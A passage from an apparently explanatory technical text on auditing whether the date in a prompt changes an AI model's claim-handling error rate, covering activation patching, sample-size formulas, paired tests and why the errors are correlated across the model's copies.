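The two prompts differ only in the date, so patching the activations at all the date's tokens before the first layer simply turns the 2026 prompt into the 2031 prompt, and the shift is certain to appear. To distinguish the routes, an experimenter can test how small a part of the activation reproduces the shift. Suppose that exchanging only the value along a direction linked to the assumed present raises the error rate from 5 to nearly 8 percent. That would support the assumed present as the route, provided that random directions and values taken from "Form 2031" don't have the same effect. If the activation from "Form 2031" raises the error rate just as much in the later layers, the digits are the better explanation.

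A 3-point shift is small for this purpose because, with about 1,000 claims per date, the difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points. An estimate such as "the patch recovers 70 percent of the effect" would therefore be very imprecise. It is better to patch on the claims where the date changes the decision, and to measure the probability of the right decision instead of counting errors.

### How many runs an audit needs

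The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the shift. To compare an error rate p₁ with another rate p₂, each date needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ reflects the acceptable risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for 5 percent. The value of z₂ reflects the chance of detecting a real shift and is 0.84 for 80 percent. For a rise from 5 to 8 percent,

n = 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

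If the experimenter compares eleven dates with the baseline, the Bonferroni correction raises z₁ to about 2.84 and n to about 1,820, for a total of nearly 22,000 runs across the twelve dates. Smaller shifts take more runs to detect. Even with just two dates, detecting a rise from 5 to 6 percent takes about 8,100 runs for each.

The formula assumes independent runs. If the model always produces the same output for the same prompt, running one claim a thousand times gives no more information than running it once, so the audit needs about 1,055 different claims.

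Testing the same claims with both dates can reduce the number needed. Suppose the later date turns 4 percent of the decisions from right to wrong and 1 percent from wrong to right. The error rate still rises by 3 points, but only 5 percent of the decisions change, and a test based on those changes needs about 430 claims. This advantage disappears if many decisions change in both directions. That may well happen, since *The Date You Didn't Set* finds that individual answers keep changing even when the average hardly does.

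### One date in every copy

A rise from 5 to 8 percent may look modest, but the date affects all copies of the assistant together. Suppose the company runs 10,000 sessions a day, each handling one claim. At an error rate of 5 percent, it can expect 500 errors, and if they are independent, chance changes that number by about

√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22

from one day to the next. A date that raises the rate to 8 percent adds 300 errors at once, almost 14 times as much.

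An equally harmful detail that varies between sessions would spread its errors across days. If each claim has its own form number, and one in twelve form numbers raises the error rate to 8 percent, the company sees about 525 errors every day, give or take 22. If one in twelve dates has the same effect, it sees about 500 errors on most days and 800 on the others. The long-run average is 525 in both cases, but with the date the extra errors fall on the same days, when the staff who correct them may be able to handle only 600.

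Running more sessions doesn't remove the date's effect. With a million sessions a day, chance typically shifts the error count by only about 0.4 percent from the expected 50,000, while the date still adds 60 percent. Checking each claim with several copies of the model may not help either. If three copies each made errors on 5 percent of the claims independently, at least two would be wrong on only 0.7 percent. But if the date makes every copy fail on the same additional claims, a majority vote will get those wrong too.

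A jump of 300 errors is easy to notice if someone counts errors every day. Finding the cause is harder, because the claims changed along with the date and the provider may also have updated its software. The company can separate these causes by running yesterday's claims again today, once with yesterday's date and once with today's. It can also run the audit with next month's dates in advance. That would catch a shift due to the date itself, but not one due to events that next month's documents will mention.
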